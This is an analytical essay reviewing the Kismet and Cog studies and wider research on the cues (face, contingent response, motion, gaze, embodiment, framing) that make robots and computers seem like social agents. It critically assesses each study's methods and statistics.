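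The participants were clearly not guessing. If all seventeen had picked words at random, the chance of eight or more getting fear right would be about one in ten thousand. But people could beat chance without recognizing the specific emotion. Somebody who could see only that a face was unpleasant might choose among anger, disgust, fear, sorrow and stern, and would be right a fifth of the time. The video test had as many words as clips, so people could also work out some answers by elimination if they assumed each word applied once.

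The samples were too small for the individual percentages to mean much. Fear received eight correct answers out of seventeen, so its true recognition rate could plausibly be between about 25 and 70 per cent. In the video test, one person changing their mind would move a score by 14 points. Breazeal notes that children do not read faces as well as adults until they are about fourteen, so a sample of adults might have done better.

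She thought the higher video scores suggested that movement helped, but said she would need more participants to be sure. The difference between the two averages is weaker evidence than it looks, because the video test left out the stern face, which people had found difficult, and gave them fewer wrong answers to choose from. For the six expressions in both tests, the means are 73.7 and 78.7 per cent, a gap of five points rather than almost seven.

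Neither test included a control face, such as a human face in the same poses or Kismet's own face with its features in meaningless positions. Without one, it is hard to tell how much of the success came from Breazeal's design and how much from people's readiness to see an emotion in any face when given a list to choose from. Her nearest comparison is with Feelix, a Lego robot face built by Lola Cañamero and Jakob Fredslund. Adults recognised its expressions 55 per cent of the time and children 48 per cent. The Feelix study used a similar multiple-choice test but a different robot and different participants, so its figures are only a rough benchmark for Kismet.

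In a smaller test, Breazeal avoided emotion words by asking ten people to match photographs of Kismet to twelve line drawings of human faces. All ten matched the angry face to the angry drawing, and seven matched fear to fear. Two people matched Kismet's disgust to a drawing of a sly grin because both faces seemed to be sneering, although their features were quite different. Most people could therefore see a resemblance between Kismet's features and human ones, but some went by the overall impression.

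The tests are good evidence that people unfamiliar with Kismet could usually name what it was displaying, but not that anyone thought the robot felt it. A child can say that a cartoon mouse is frightened without believing that the drawing feels fear. The questionnaires had no option for people who thought the robot was expressing nothing. They also presented each expression without context, whereas a person who had just shaken a toy at Kismet would have had a good clue to why it looked frightened.

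### Whether faces show basic emotions

Breazeal chose her main expressions from a theory that psychologists dispute. Paul Ekman and others argue that evolution gave people a few basic emotions, usually including anger, disgust, fear, joy, sorrow and surprise, each with its own function and a facial expression that people across cultures recognise. Russell asked what observers can read from a face, and argued that they see broad qualities such as pleasantness and arousal. Kismet combined the two approaches, with emotion processes that included Ekman's six categories and a face that blended expressions along continuous dimensions. The tests mostly covered the categories.

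The dispute later turned to whether people make these faces when they feel the emotions. Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019). They concluded that people scowl in anger or smile in happiness more often than chance would predict, but that the link varies greatly with culture, situation and the individual, and that the same facial movement can accompany several different emotions. On this view, agreement about a posed scowl shows that people share a stereotype of anger, not that they can detect it.

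*Emotion Expression in HRI*, a paper on human–robot interaction, treats emotional displays as a way for people to coordinate their views of a situation. It cites a study in which a father stayed calm while his daughter told an upsetting story, and so treated her as overreacting. It also cites evidence that people's expressions while listening to a story follow convention rather than their own emotions. If this is right, a robot that always displays its internal state may show an expression that doesn't suit the conversation.

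These criticisms cast more doubt on Kismet's resemblance to human emotion than on its ability to communicate. A designer can use a stereotype that everybody recognises, whether or not people's own faces follow it. Kismet's expressions were also more dependable than a person's in one respect, because Breazeal had linked the fearful face to the fear process. But she also gave it conventional displays, such as a greeting in which it smiled and waggled its ears. The emotion system did not directly generate this fixed routine, so Kismet's smile did not always mean that its valence was high.

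## What happened when people met Kismet

The people who filled in Breazeal's questionnaires could look at Kismet but not affect it. In other studies, she filmed people interacting with the working robot. Adults adjusted how and when they spoke to fit Kismet's reactions. Children did some of this too, but many also kept up what they saw as a friendship with the robot while it was malfunctioning and hardly reacting.

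### Taking turns

In conversation, an adult typically starts to speak about a quarter of a second after the other person stops. Kismet needed at least half a second, so somebody who kept to the usual rhythm might decide it had nothing to say and start again just as it began to answer. Breazeal (2002), in *Regulation and Entrainment in Human–Robot Interaction*, describes how she used the signals that people give each other to slow the exchange down:

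- To take a turn, Kismet looked away or leaned back a little, and then began to babble.
- To keep its turn during a pause, it looked to one side.
- To end its turn, it stopped babbling and looked back at the person, often with a blink.
- To hand the turn over, it raised its brows or leaned forward, and held the pose for a few seconds until the person spoke.

Kismet followed these only as rules of thumb, because Breazeal did not want the performance to look canned.

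Four people new to Kismet, two male and two female, aged 12 to 28, each had a "play" conversation with the robot. Breazeal told them it babbled and did not understand English. Her lecture slides from the same year list five participants aged 25 to 28, but their percentages are the averages of the four sessions in the paper.

She counted an interruption when both parties spoke at once, and a missed turn when one failed to speak and left an awkward pause. These problems tended to cluster, with smooth stretches in between.

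| | Visitor 1 | Visitor 2 | Visitor 3 | Visitor 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of session | 2 min 47 s | 2 min | 1 min 57 s | 5 min 48 s |
| Speaking turns | 42 | 53 | 45 | 106 |
| Clean turns | 35 | 45 | 38 | 83 |
| Interruptions | 4 | 4 | 5 | 16 |
| Missed turns | 3 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Smooth stretches, in order (seconds) | 13, 17, 19, 65, 37 | 7, 21, 44, 37 | 7, 26, 35, 41 | 6, 15, 24, 53, 18, 58, 45, 80 |

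The lengths of the smooth stretches come from the time codes on the recordings, because Breazeal's column seems to mix seconds with numbers of turns. On average, 82.5 per cent of turns were clean.

At first the visitors spoke in long phrases and expected an immediate answer, and Kismet often interrupted them within the first few exchanges. Kismet did not learn, but the visitors later adapted by using shorter phrases, waiting longer and watching the robot more carefully. Breazeal calls this entrainment, the gradual matching of two parties' timing or posture during an exchange.

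Breazeal's interruption counts cover whole sessions, and her evidence for improvement is that the smooth stretches grew longer. In all four sessions the first stretch was the shortest. If the clusters of problems had fallen at random, this would happen only about once in 640 times (1/5 × 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/8). She writes that the stretches became progressively longer for each person, but this is slightly overstated, since Visitor 4's dropped from 53 seconds to 18 halfway through. Visitor 4 also had the lowest share of clean turns, 78 per cent, despite having by far the longest session, which steady improvement should have favoured. Still, people clearly got past the worst of the problems within the first half-minute or so.

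It is less clear whether Kismet's eyebrows helped visitors know when to speak. Breazeal reports that visitors often spoke within a second of the robot raising its brows or leaning forward, and that they became more likely to wait for this signal. But Kismet gave the signal after it finished babbling, so a visitor who ignored its face and listened for silence would have spoken at about the same time. Visitors may have learned to wait simply because the robot was slow.

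Some of the interruptions also happened because Kismet could store only a limited amount of speech. When a person talked past the limit, it processed what it had and answered in the middle of their sentence. In one filmed conversation, it did this to someone trying to dominate the exchange. After a few utterances, the person switched to short phrases with long pauses, much as they might with an impatient listener, and the conversation became smooth again.

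### Praising and scolding

Breazeal asked five women to test Kismet's tone-of-voice recogniser by praising, scolding and soothing the robot and getting its attention, and to signal when they felt it had understood. All five repeated themselves, with variations, until its expression changed.

When a woman who was complimenting Kismet said "Who's the pretty robot?", it lowered its head and looked sad. She sat back and softly said "Oh no". Then she leaned far forward and told it in a high, excited voice that it was great, and Kismet raised its head, pricked up its ears and smiled. She complimented it once more, Kismet smiled broadly, and she signalled that it had understood.

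The women also noticed how strongly Kismet reacted. When one woman scolded it, Kismet bowed its head and drooped its ears. She scolded it again, and its ears fell further, it looked away and it frowned. She accepted that she had got through to it only after this stronger reaction, although on other occasions a weaker one was enough.

Sometimes a woman and Kismet ended up in the same posture. When she scolded it, it dipped its head. She then lowered her own head and scolded it more sternly, and it sank further, until both looked thoroughly dejected. Breazeal calls this affective mirroring and describes it as mutual. But Kismet could match a person's posture without copying it, because a scolding tone made it slouch and praise made it lean forward, whatever the speaker's posture. People also tend to lean forward when they praise a baby or a robot.

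Several of the women stopped immediately after a successful scolding, looked at the experimenter with an anguished expression and said they felt "terrible" or "guilty". One apologised to the robot, and Breazeal adds in her 2003 paper that apologies were common throughout the scolding sessions.

These reactions have more than one possible explanation. The women had been told to scold a robot that had done nothing wrong, while the experimenter watched, and some people would feel uncomfortable doing that even to a teddy bear. But the guilt came just after Kismet's face fell in response to the scolding, so its expression probably contributed. Breazeal does not say how many of the five women felt guilty.

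The women's signals are also weak evidence that Kismet had recognised their tone. A person who keeps talking to a robot that has only a few expressions will eventually see the right one, even if the robot chooses at random. The study would have been stronger if Breazeal had reported how often the program had classified a woman's tone correctly before she gave her signal.

Breazeal argues that people found these encounters compelling largely because Kismet's reactions fitted their behaviour on a timescale of less than a second. This may be true of its gaze and movements, but its emotional reaction to speech was slower.

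### Sixty children

*Encounters with Kismet and Cog*, by Turkle, Breazeal and colleagues, describes what happened when sixty children met the two MIT robots in the summer of 2001. Sherry Turkle is a clinical psychologist and ethnographer, and Brian Scassellati, another member of the team, was Cog's chief developer. The paper gives the children's ages as 8 to 13, although several of the children it describes were between 5 and 7. Families volunteered in response to an invitation to a study of what children think about robots, so robot enthusiasts were probably overrepresented.

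Each child spent about twenty minutes with a robot, then had an interview and a group session. Researchers stayed in the room and stepped in if a child seemed anxious or asked for guidance. Most children met only one of the robots. Neither robot worked reliably. Kismet sometimes failed to hear people, follow their eyes or produce sounds, and one of Cog's arms didn't work all summer. Turkle and colleagues call the work exploratory rather than experimental, and they describe individual children (under false names) instead of counting answers.

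The interviewers asked whether the robot was alive and why. Most children thought it was "sort of alive". Nine-year-old Imani was sure that Kismet was alive because it talked and moved like a person. She said that if she took it home, she would give it food and water, a Tylenol when it felt sick, and a television so it could see other robots. Mandi, also nine, thought Kismet was a baby girl who had come out of a stomach. She judged it slightly older than her six-week-old sister because it spoke better.

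In Turkle's earlier research, children had decided whether a computer toy was alive by what it could do, such as solve a puzzle. The children who met Kismet and Cog talked more about their relationship with the robot and whether it liked them. When Kismet said a child's name, even the oldest and most sceptical children took this as proof that it liked that child. When it said another child's name instead, children felt hurt and argued about whom it preferred, although Kismet could not tell them apart and so had no preference among them.

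Many children said the robot could be a friend. Eight-year-old Eugene thought from Kismet's smile that it would make a good one. At the end of his visit he asked it again and again to say "I love you", and looked ready to cry when it stayed silent. A few minutes later it made some sounds, and he decided, with obvious relief, that it had said the words.

A few children doubted that a robot could be a close friend. Steven, 13, thought that Cog could be a friend but not a good friend, because it had no heart and would not feel things strongly. His friend Philip agreed that it could have "a broken eye, but not a heartbreak". A ten-year-old who had just played with Kismet wanted a robot at home but did not think it could be her best friend, because it might know everything and always correct her.

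Children in the study explained Kismet's failures by saying that it was deaf, shy, ill, asleep or too young to understand. Chi, aged six, visited while Kismet's microphone was broken and it was making incoherent sounds. He concluded that it was speaking Korean, a language he did not know. Jonathan, aged eight, showed Kismet a toy dinosaur and heard something like "Derksherk", which he took to be either its name for the toy or its best attempt at the word. When it later stopped talking, he suggested that it was bored, then that it could not hear him well, and finally that it liked his brothers better.

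A roboticist told Eugene that Kismet was broken and explained how it worked. Eugene replied that it was sleeping with its eyes open, as his father did. Some children got angry instead. Six-year-old Adam told Kismet to shut up and pushed a metal object and a toy caterpillar into its mouth. But even he didn't walk away, and he complained that Kismet was not paying attention to him.

Scassellati did not want children to leave the laboratory thinking that Cog was alive. After their individual sessions with Cog, he showed thirty of them the computers that ran it and the monitors that displayed what its cameras saw, then let them control its movements. Turkle and colleagues had expected this to weaken the children's sense that Cog could think and feel, but they report that it had very little visible effect. It did reinforce the view of a few children who had treated the robots as mechanisms from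 the start.

Nine-year-old Blair correctly worked out that Cog was looking at her because of her bright shirt. She enjoyed operating the robot, then said that losing the use of its arm had probably hurt its feelings. An interviewer pointed out that she had earlier called Cog alive because it moved by itself, but this time she had been moving it. Blair answered that it had felt more alive this time, perhaps because she got to move it.

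Turkle and colleagues compare the demonstration to telling a child that her best friend's mind consists of electrical impulses and chemical reactions. The child may accept this and find it irrelevant to the friendship. The comparison is a good one, and it makes the result less surprising. Scassellati explained how Cog saw and moved. A child could believe all of it and still think that Cog had feelings, since how people see and move can also be explained by their parts. The demonstration would have been a harder test if he had said that Cog felt nothing and shown which parts of the program made it seem to have feelings.

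The result also applies mainly to Cog. The team explained Kismet's workings to some children, but less systematically. Jonathan saw the display of what Kismet was "hearing" and read the sounds back to it, hoping to speak its language.

### How much came from the visitors

Jonathan, Chi and Eugene did most of the work in their conversations with Kismet. Critics of social robotics argue that this is common, and that researchers and journalists also do much of it.

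Lucy Suchman, who studies how people and machines are brought together in design and everyday use, makes the argument in several places. In *Feminist Research at the Digital/Material Boundary* (2016), she says that most robot demonstrations are "very carefully constrained and framed" to show off particular features. Her main example is Mertz, a later sociable robot that spent a week in a lobby at MIT, where a group of passers-by filmed themselves with it. She says they did everything they could to be good partners for the robot, even turning themselves into slightly cartoonish characters to suit it. When they turned back to each other to laugh, Mertz became an object again.

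Suchman says that Mertz "entrained" these people, the same word Breazeal uses for what Kismet did to its visitors. Breazeal considers it a success when people shorten their phrases and wait for the robot. Suchman could be describing the same behavior, but she sees people becoming more robotic so that the robot can seem more human.

Suchman had already used Kismet as one of three cases in her 2011 article *Subject objects*, which argues that the life of a laboratory robot depends on the continuing labour of the people attached to it. In *Agencies in Technology Design*, she draws a more general point from the theorist Donna Haraway, that a machine appears more mysterious and more capable than it is when an account leaves out the work people do to make an encounter with it succeed. Alač and colleagues similarly complain that social roboticists' reports of their experiments do not discuss the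 roboticists' own involvement.

Breazeal's paper on the live studies is open to this criticism. Its accompanying videos are samples from longer recordings, and the text hardly mentions the experimenter until a woman who feels guilty looks round at her. The paper on the children reveals more, because it prints some of the researchers' side of the conversation. When a nine-year-old named Jazmyn said that a new version of Cog should dance, Scassellati asked whether it should dance for her or with her, and then whether she wanted to dance with the robot. She did, but he had brought up the idea. Kismet heard the children through their clip-on microphones, but the researchers told them the microphones were there to help record the conversation. A child who thought Kismet was listening with its big pink ears therefore had no particular reason to doubt it.

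Journalists also described Kismet in social terms. Discover opens its profile with Kismet sitting idle on a workbench, looking "lonely" and searching the room for someone. This is a fair reading of the display, since Breazeal used the same word for an under-stimulated social drive, but readers meet a needy character before they learn about the drive. Techgnosis' *Mind and Philosophy* is more candid about the design's effect, remarking that the ears and eyes alone are enough to produce gooey feelings.

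Suchman holds that anyone's capacity to act, a surgeon's as much as a robot's, arises from arrangements of people and things. On this view, no fixed share of the encounter may belong to Kismet. But researchers can still change one part of the arrangement, such as the timing of the robot's responses, and see whether the encounter changes.

People in both studies responded to what Kismet did, including its mistakes, which suggests that they were not supplying the whole interaction themselves. When Kismet looked sad after a compliment, the woman speaking to it noticed at once, changed her voice and kept going until it smiled. Visitors in the turn-taking study likewise changed their phrasing after Kismet interrupted them. Breazeal could measure some of these effects in seconds and turns.

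The children's behaviour supports the critics more. Children took Kismet's babble for Korean, the name of a dinosaur or "I love you", and its silence for sleep. Kismet's responses still affected their moods. Eugene was miserable when it was silent and delighted when it spoke. But whatever Kismet did or didn't do, few of the children seem to have decided that nobody was there. Kismet's behaviour probably shaped how an encounter went from moment to moment, but much of what the children believed about its feelings for them came from the children themselves.

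### What a controlled comparison would have needed

None of the three studies had a control group, so they cannot separate the effect of Kismet's responses from that of its face, or from people's general willingness to play along. Breazeal's slides describe a more controlled study by Cory Kidd, a master's student at MIT. Thirty-two adults each interacted with a human, a robot and an animated character, which asked them to move coloured blocks. Participants saw only the eyes of each and heard the same recorded voice from all three. The timing was fixed, and Kidd used all six possible orders of presentation. When asked how often each had seemed really alive and interacting with them, participants gave the human an average of 5.88 out of 7, the robot 3.97 and the animation 3.31.

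Breazeal does not identify the robot as Kismet. A hidden operator controlled the characters. Because the timing was the same throughout, the study could compare a robot with a picture on a screen but could not test whether well-timed responses matter.

To test that with Kismet, Breazeal could have recorded the robot's movements and babble during one person's visit and replayed them to somebody else. The second person would have seen the robot smile just as often, but the timing and kind of its responses would not have been contingent on what that person had just done. If the smooth stretches had grown just as quickly with the replay, Kismet's responsiveness could not have been the reason. A third group could have met a Kismet that answered on time but kept its brows, gaze and neck still, which would have shown whether visitors were reading its face or just waiting for silence.

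The comparison needed many more than four people, assigned to the versions at random, and the people counting interruptions on the recordings should not have known which version they were watching. To test what caused the guilt, some of the women could have scolded a Kismet that stayed cheerful, with nobody else in the room. To test whether the demonstration influenced the children, Scassellati could have given it to a randomly chosen half and spent the same time chatting with the other half about something else. An interviewer who did not know which group each child was in could then have asked whether Cog was alive.

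## Which cues make a machine seem like a social agent

Kismet had a moving face, a babyish look, a voice, quick reactions and a body in the same room as its visitors, so the visitors' behaviour cannot show which of these mattered most. Other researchers have tested such cues one at a time, usually with objects much simpler than Kismet. Their measures of success varied widely, from adults describing a triangle as a bully to infants turning to look where a fake-fur object was pointing.

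### Motion

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box that opened and closed. The shapes had no faces and made no sounds, but viewers still tended to describe them as characters with motives, who chased one another, fought and hid.

Only some kinds of movement have this effect. Bartneck, Kanda and colleagues write in *The Perception of Animacy and Intelligence Based on a Robot's Embodiment* (2007) that shapes on a screen can seem alive, particularly when they change course irregularly or appear to avoid obstacles or head for a goal. Xu, Chen and You describe similar results with robots in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot* (2023). In one experiment, gestures did more than random movements to make people like a robot and want to use it again. Another suggested that people tend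 to see robots as social actors when the robots move at about human speed.

Some roboticists have built machines that can do little except move. Keepon, a small yellow robot by Hideki Kozima, looks like two stacked balls. Its four degrees of freedom, compared with Kismet's 21, let it nod, turn, rock from side to side and bob up and down. Kozima and his colleagues have used it in research, therapy and entertainment. The Greeting Machine is even more abstract, with only a small ball that rolls over a larger dome. Its builders wanted to see whether this movement was enough to make an encounter feel friendly or unfriendly. Hu, Sivapurapu and colleagues (2025) cite it in *ELEGNT* as evidence that approaching or avoiding alone can convey an intention and give people a good or bad experience.

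### Apple's lamp

Hu and colleagues, who work at Apple, built a robot of their own that looks like a desk lamp, inspired by the lamps in Pixar's short film *Luxo Jr.* Its arm has six degrees of freedom, and its head contains a light, a projector and a camera. They wanted to compare a lamp that moves only to get a job done with one that also moves expressively, and they put the difference in a formula:

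total utility = F + γE

F measures whether the lamp reaches its goal, such as shining on the right page of a book. E measures how well its path conveys intention, attention, attitude or emotion, and γ is the weight given to E. When γ is zero, expression has no effect on how the lamp moves. Researchers and animators designed the movements for the study by hand and recorded them in advance, so the formula describes the two lamps but not how the team programmed them.

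In one task, a person tells the lamp to move to a spot it can't reach. The plain lamp stretches until it hits its limit and then reports the error aloud. The expressive lamp hesitates, strains toward the spot, looks back at the person and shakes its head before speaking.

The team recruited 30 people within the company and kept the results of the 21 who completed the study and spent at least ten minutes on it. Participants watched videos of both lamps doing six tasks and rated each on six scales from 0 to 100. The expressive lamp averaged 56 and the plain one 29. The gap was largest for whether the robot seemed to have a character and smallest for how intelligent it seemed. Many viewers compared the expressive lamp to a puppy or a child and the plain one to a tool.

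Hu and colleagues report a t value of 19.85, which makes the result look stronger than it should. That is about the value one would get by treating all 756 ratings of each lamp as independent, although they came from only 21 people. The lamps' ratings still differ by about one standard deviation, so the difference would probably remain significant in a test that accounted for repeated ratings by the same person.

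The cause of the difference is less certain. In the music task, the plain lamp stayed still while the expressive one danced, so viewers were partly comparing movement with no movement. In another task, both lamps reminded someone to drink water, but only the expressive one pushed the cup toward them, and a viewer might credit it with more concern because it had helped. The expressive lamp did better in the social tasks than in the practical ones. When it lit a photograph, projected a video or reported an error, viewers did not find it reliably more intelligent or engaging than the plain lamp, and some found its extra movement distracting.

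One viewer particularly liked the dancing because the lamp appeared to be "dancing bigger because she was dancing bigger". The lamp was playing back recorded movements and was not responding to the woman in the video, so the viewer saw a contingent response where there was none. A contingent response is one whose timing and kind depend on what the other party has just done.

### Contingent response

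People can treat even a very odd object as if it had a mind simply because it responds to what they do. In *Whose gaze will infants follow?*, Johnson, Slaughter and Carey (1998) sat 12-month-olds opposite a furry brown object about the size of a dog. Its only distinct body part was a bulge at one end. For some infants, it had eyes, a nose and ears. For the others, it had no face, only a single hole at the front for a light.

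Experimenters hidden behind a curtain made the object beep when the infant made a sound and flash its lights when the infant moved. For other infants, the object beeped and flashed by the same amount and at the same rate, but on a schedule copied from a different infant's session, so it was not reacting to them. For comparison, a fifth group sat opposite an adult who responded with winks and remarks such as "really".

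After a minute the object gave a long beep and turned 45 degrees toward one of two lamps. The researchers counted how often the infant then looked to that side and subtracted the looks to the other side. A positive score meant that infants tended to follow the turn.

| What the infant faced | Infants | Average score | Looked mostly the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive adult | 15 | 1.62 | 10 |
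| Responsive object with a face | 13 | 1.54 | 10 |
| Responsive object without a face | 20 | 1.35 | 14 |
| Unresponsive object with a face | 13 | 1.18 | 8 |
| Unresponsive object without a face | 19 | −0.46 | 6 |

Infants followed the object if it had a face or if it responded to them, and having both added little. They followed it roughly as readily as they followed the adult, although with groups this small the study could easily have missed a modest difference. When the object had neither, the infants did not reliably follow it, even though it beeped, flashed and turned in the same way.

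Infants who faced the unresponsive, faceless object looked away from it about as often as the others did, nearly four times per turn, but they didn't look in the direction it had turned. This suggests that the responsive object hadn't merely kept infants more alert.

Infants in the responsive groups may also have been influenced by seeing the object interact with an adult, not only by its replies to them. Before the test, an assistant greeted the object and waved goodbye to it in front of the infant. The responsive object turned to the assistant, beeped in reply to the greeting and flashed its lights at the wave, while the unresponsive one stayed silent and still.

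Watching such an exchange does seem to be enough for adults. In an earlier experiment, Johnson had adults watch an experimenter interact with the same object and then describe what they had seen. If the object had a face or was responsive, they explained its turning in mental terms, such as wanting someone to talk to it. When it had neither, none of them did, and most called it a brown thing that made noise and turned.

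This helps explain why the triangles in Heider and Simmel's film seemed like social agents despite offering so few cues. The unresponsive furry object also moved by itself, but not in response to anyone. The triangles moved in relation to each other, so that when one advanced another retreated. Movement seems to suggest a mind mainly when it appears to depend on somebody or something else, and an onlooker can see this without taking part.

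### Sound without words

Roboticists use the term semantic-free utterances for sounds that convey something without words, such as Kismet's babble and the beeps of simpler robots. Infants in the unresponsive groups heard as many beeps from the furry object as the other infants did, but when the object had no face, these beeps did nothing to make them follow it. Beeps that answered the infants' own sounds helped get infants to follow it, though how much is unclear because the object also flashed its lights in response to movement.

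A robot that uses words can seem less like a social agent if its voice doesn't suit it. Several people who watched Apple's lamp found its movements endearing but its speech stiff and automated, and said the voice made it seem less friendly. Xu and colleagues describe a study in which people trusted a computer character more when its face and voice matched, even if both were obviously artificial. Participants were less willing to tell private things to a character with a humanlike face and a machine voice, or a machine face and a humanlike voice. Babble may therefore have suited Kismet better than fluent English, since people don't expect a creature with a baby's face to speak in sentences.

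### Gaze and orientation

The faceless furry object had no eyes, so the infants who followed it must have relied on the way its body turned. Brooks and Meltzoff (2005) describe a study in which infants of this age (12 months) responded similarly to people, generally following the direction of an adult's head rather than the adult's eyes. By 18 months they showed some sensitivity to the eyes as well. Brooks and Meltzoff caution that tests like this may underestimate infants, because an adult whose head and eyes point in different directions gives contradictory signals.

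A robot's earlier behavior also affects whether infants follow its gaze. *Effects of Framing a Robot as a Social Agent*, by Kory Westlund, Martinez and colleagues, cites work by Andrew Meltzoff and colleagues in which infants were more likely to look where a robot looked if it had behaved sociably. Turning to look at something may therefore be a weak cue by itself, and a stronger one when the robot already seems to be a partner.

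Psychologists disagree about whether an infant who follows a gaze thinks that somebody is looking at something. Six-month-olds follow an adult's gaze after eye contact and baby talk, but in some experiments they also followed it after the adult shivered, which suggests that any striking behaviour might be enough. The furry object's flashing and beeping were striking too, but infants did not follow it when it had no face and the flashes and beeps were unrelated to their own behaviour.

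The evidence that gaze affects how people treat a robot is clearer for adults. Xu and colleagues report an experiment in which people felt more moral pressure and were more willing to donate money when a robot used eye gaze. But adults may also need to believe that the robot can see. Several people who watched Apple's lamp thought it was paying attention when it turned toward the person giving it instructions, but one viewer assumed its head had no camera and said the way it looked at some notes seemed fake.

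### In the room or on a screen

In Cory Kidd's study comparing a robot with an animated character, the robot seemed somewhat more alive. But it differed from the character both in being a physical machine and in being in the room. Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues had people move books around with the same humanoid robot, either beside them or on a live video feed. People greeted the robot and cooperated with it in both cases, but when it was in the room, they kept a greater distance from it and were more likely to obey its request to throw books in the bin.

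Other experiments have mostly also found that a robot is more persuasive and makes a better impression in person than on a screen. But people respond to a filmed robot much as they do to an animated character. This suggests that the effect comes from being in the same place as the robot, rather than from knowing that it is a physical object.

More recent results are mixed. *Are robots social beings?* (2025) links physical embodiment to higher reported social presence, but also reports that different measures of social presence did not always give the same result. Pooled results from thirty studies with 1,944 participants show no reliable overall difference between physical and virtual robots in social presence or in how well people accept them. Having the robot in the room probably matters in some situations, such as when it asks for something, but makes little difference in others.

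The kind of body seems to matter even less. Bartneck and colleagues had 62 people in Japan play a code-breaking game with one of two robots, iCat or Robovie II. iCat is 38 centimetres tall and has an expressive face but no arms. Robovie II is three times as tall and can gesture with its arms, but its face does not move. A hidden experimenter made both follow the same script. People looked at iCat more often and judged Robovie more intelligent, but they found the two about equally lifelike and hesitated about equally long before switching them off. The study was too small to rule out a moderate difference, although in an earlier experiment by the same group, changing how cleverly a robot played did affect how long people hesitated.

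### What people are told

The same robot can also be introduced in different ways. Kory Westlund and colleagues, including Breazeal, introduced 22 children aged three to seven to Tega, a fluffy robot with an animated face. For half the children, an experimenter called Tega their new friend and spoke of what "you two" were going to do together. For the others, the experimenter called Tega a robot and referred to it as "it". The children then looked at some odd pictures with Tega and played a sorting game with it for about ten minutes. Another experimenter, who did not know which introduction the child had heard, controlled what Tega said and did.

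The introduction made very little difference. Children in the two groups spoke, smiled and laughed about the same amount, and were about equally likely to say goodbye. They gave similar answers to questions about the robot, and almost all said it could be their friend. When an adult interrupted the game to put Tega away, the two groups were equally willing to let its turn be cut short.

Children who had heard that Tega was a machine looked at it more during the picture task (46 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent), but those who had heard that it was a friend looked at it more during part of the sorting game (49 per cent, compared with 20 per cent). Kory Westlund and colleagues suggest that the machine seemed more novel at first, while the friend later attracted the sort of attention people give to somebody they are talking to. This may be right, but an explanation that fits both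 more looking and less looking is hard to test. The study also made many comparisons, and both results were only just statistically significant, so they could easily be due to chance.

In the most interesting result, more than half of the parents whose children had met a "friend" remarked, without being asked, that their child had been less shy or more talkative than usual. None of the parents in the other group did. With about eleven children in each group, the study could detect only very large effects on most of its measures, and the finding about parents' remarks also needs to be repeated.

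Adults may be more sensitive to such descriptions. Kory Westlund and colleagues cite an experiment in which adults shared a simple reaction task with a humanoid robot. The adults responded faster when told that the robot was an active, intelligent agent than when told that it merely followed commands. People usually speed up on this task when they do it with another person. In another study, adults automatically imitated a figure's movements more when they believed it was animate.

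In Turkle's study, showing children how Cog worked had made as little difference as the introductions did with Tega. When a robot is in front of a child and responding, the child seems to judge it mainly by how it responds.

### Treating computers socially out of habit

Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass thought that people automatically respond socially to a machine that gives social signals, such as praise for a job well done, even if they believe nothing special about it. They argued that the human brain responds this way because it evolved in a world where only living things, and mostly other people, behaved socially. They thought everyone does this, including experienced computer users. Nass and his colleagues named the idea Computers Are Social Actors, or CASA.

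This differs from anthropomorphism, which Reeves and Nass understood as consciously thinking of a computer as having human qualities. According to the CASA account, a person can know that a computer has no feelings and still be polite to it, just as someone might apologise after bumping into a shop-window dummy.

People tend to be kinder about somebody's work when that person is the one asking. In 1994, Nass and colleagues tested whether people treat a computer the same way, using an ordinary desktop computer that had no face or voice and never referred to itself as "I". It taught people some facts about American culture, tested them and then praised its own teaching. One group then rated its performance on the same computer, a second on an identical computer in another room, and a third on paper. On a nine-point scale, the average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other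 one.

Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment in the Netherlands with the original scripts and 132 participants. The average was 5.7 in both groups. The original comparison had only ten people in each group and found a difference of about one and a half standard deviations, which is surprisingly large for politeness toward a computer. The replication rules out a difference close to that size.

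Heyselaar's explanation is that computers were still new as social partners in the early 1990s, and that people have since got used to them. She cites studies that found the effect with new technology, such as a talking navigation system in 2005 and a robot asking for directions in 2016, and others that didn't find it with technology that was no longer new, such as a chatbot in 2003 and robots in 2021. This evidence is not very convincing, because chatbots were still fairly new in 2003 and it's easy to decide which technologies were new once the results are known.

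The 1994 result might also have been a fluke, or at least have greatly exaggerated a small effect. Heyselaar considers another possibility, that people today assume all computers share information, so participants were polite on both. The identical scores are compatible with this, since both were about as high as the polite score in 1994. Repeating the experiment but telling participants that the two machines were not connected would help test this explanation.

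Robots do not seem to receive ordinary human courtesy automatically either. *One size fits all?* adapted a test of small considerate choices so that the partner was a robot, and participants did not show it the same consideration that people show other humans.

Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, pooled 146 studies that compared a human partner with a chatbot, virtual character or robot that did the same job equally well. People were less generous to the machines, for example when deciding how to share money, and felt less guilt toward them. They also found the machines slightly less socially present. But they adapted to a machine's behaviour and timing about as much as to a person's, and there was strong evidence of no real difference in this respect.

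Reeves and Nass may therefore have been right about some habits and wrong about others. Matching a partner's rhythm takes little thought, and people seem to do it with almost anything that takes part in an exchange, as visitors did when they fell in with Kismet's slow pace. Politeness and generosity depend more on whether people think anyone will benefit. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) accepts that an ordinary desktop no longer produces the effect and asks "which configurations of a computer make it a social actor again".

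### Which cues are enough, and for how long

Most experiments with robots cannot show which cues a machine needs to seem like a social agent, because they add a cue to a machine that already has several others. Xu and colleagues pooled studies of this kind, covering 2,498 people for social presence and 4,147 for trust. Social cues had a small effect overall, but changes to a robot's face or movement had medium to large ones. These results show which improvements to a robot are worth making, but not whether it would still seem social without those cues.

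The furry object is better evidence because it had few other cues. Either a face or contingent responses were enough for infants to follow it and for adults to describe it in mental terms. Motion can be enough for adults if it appears to respond to something, as in Heider and Simmel's film. Wordless sounds and head turns probably aren't enough without one of these cues. The robot's presence in the room and a friendly introduction seem only to strengthen an impression that people have already formed, often only slightly.

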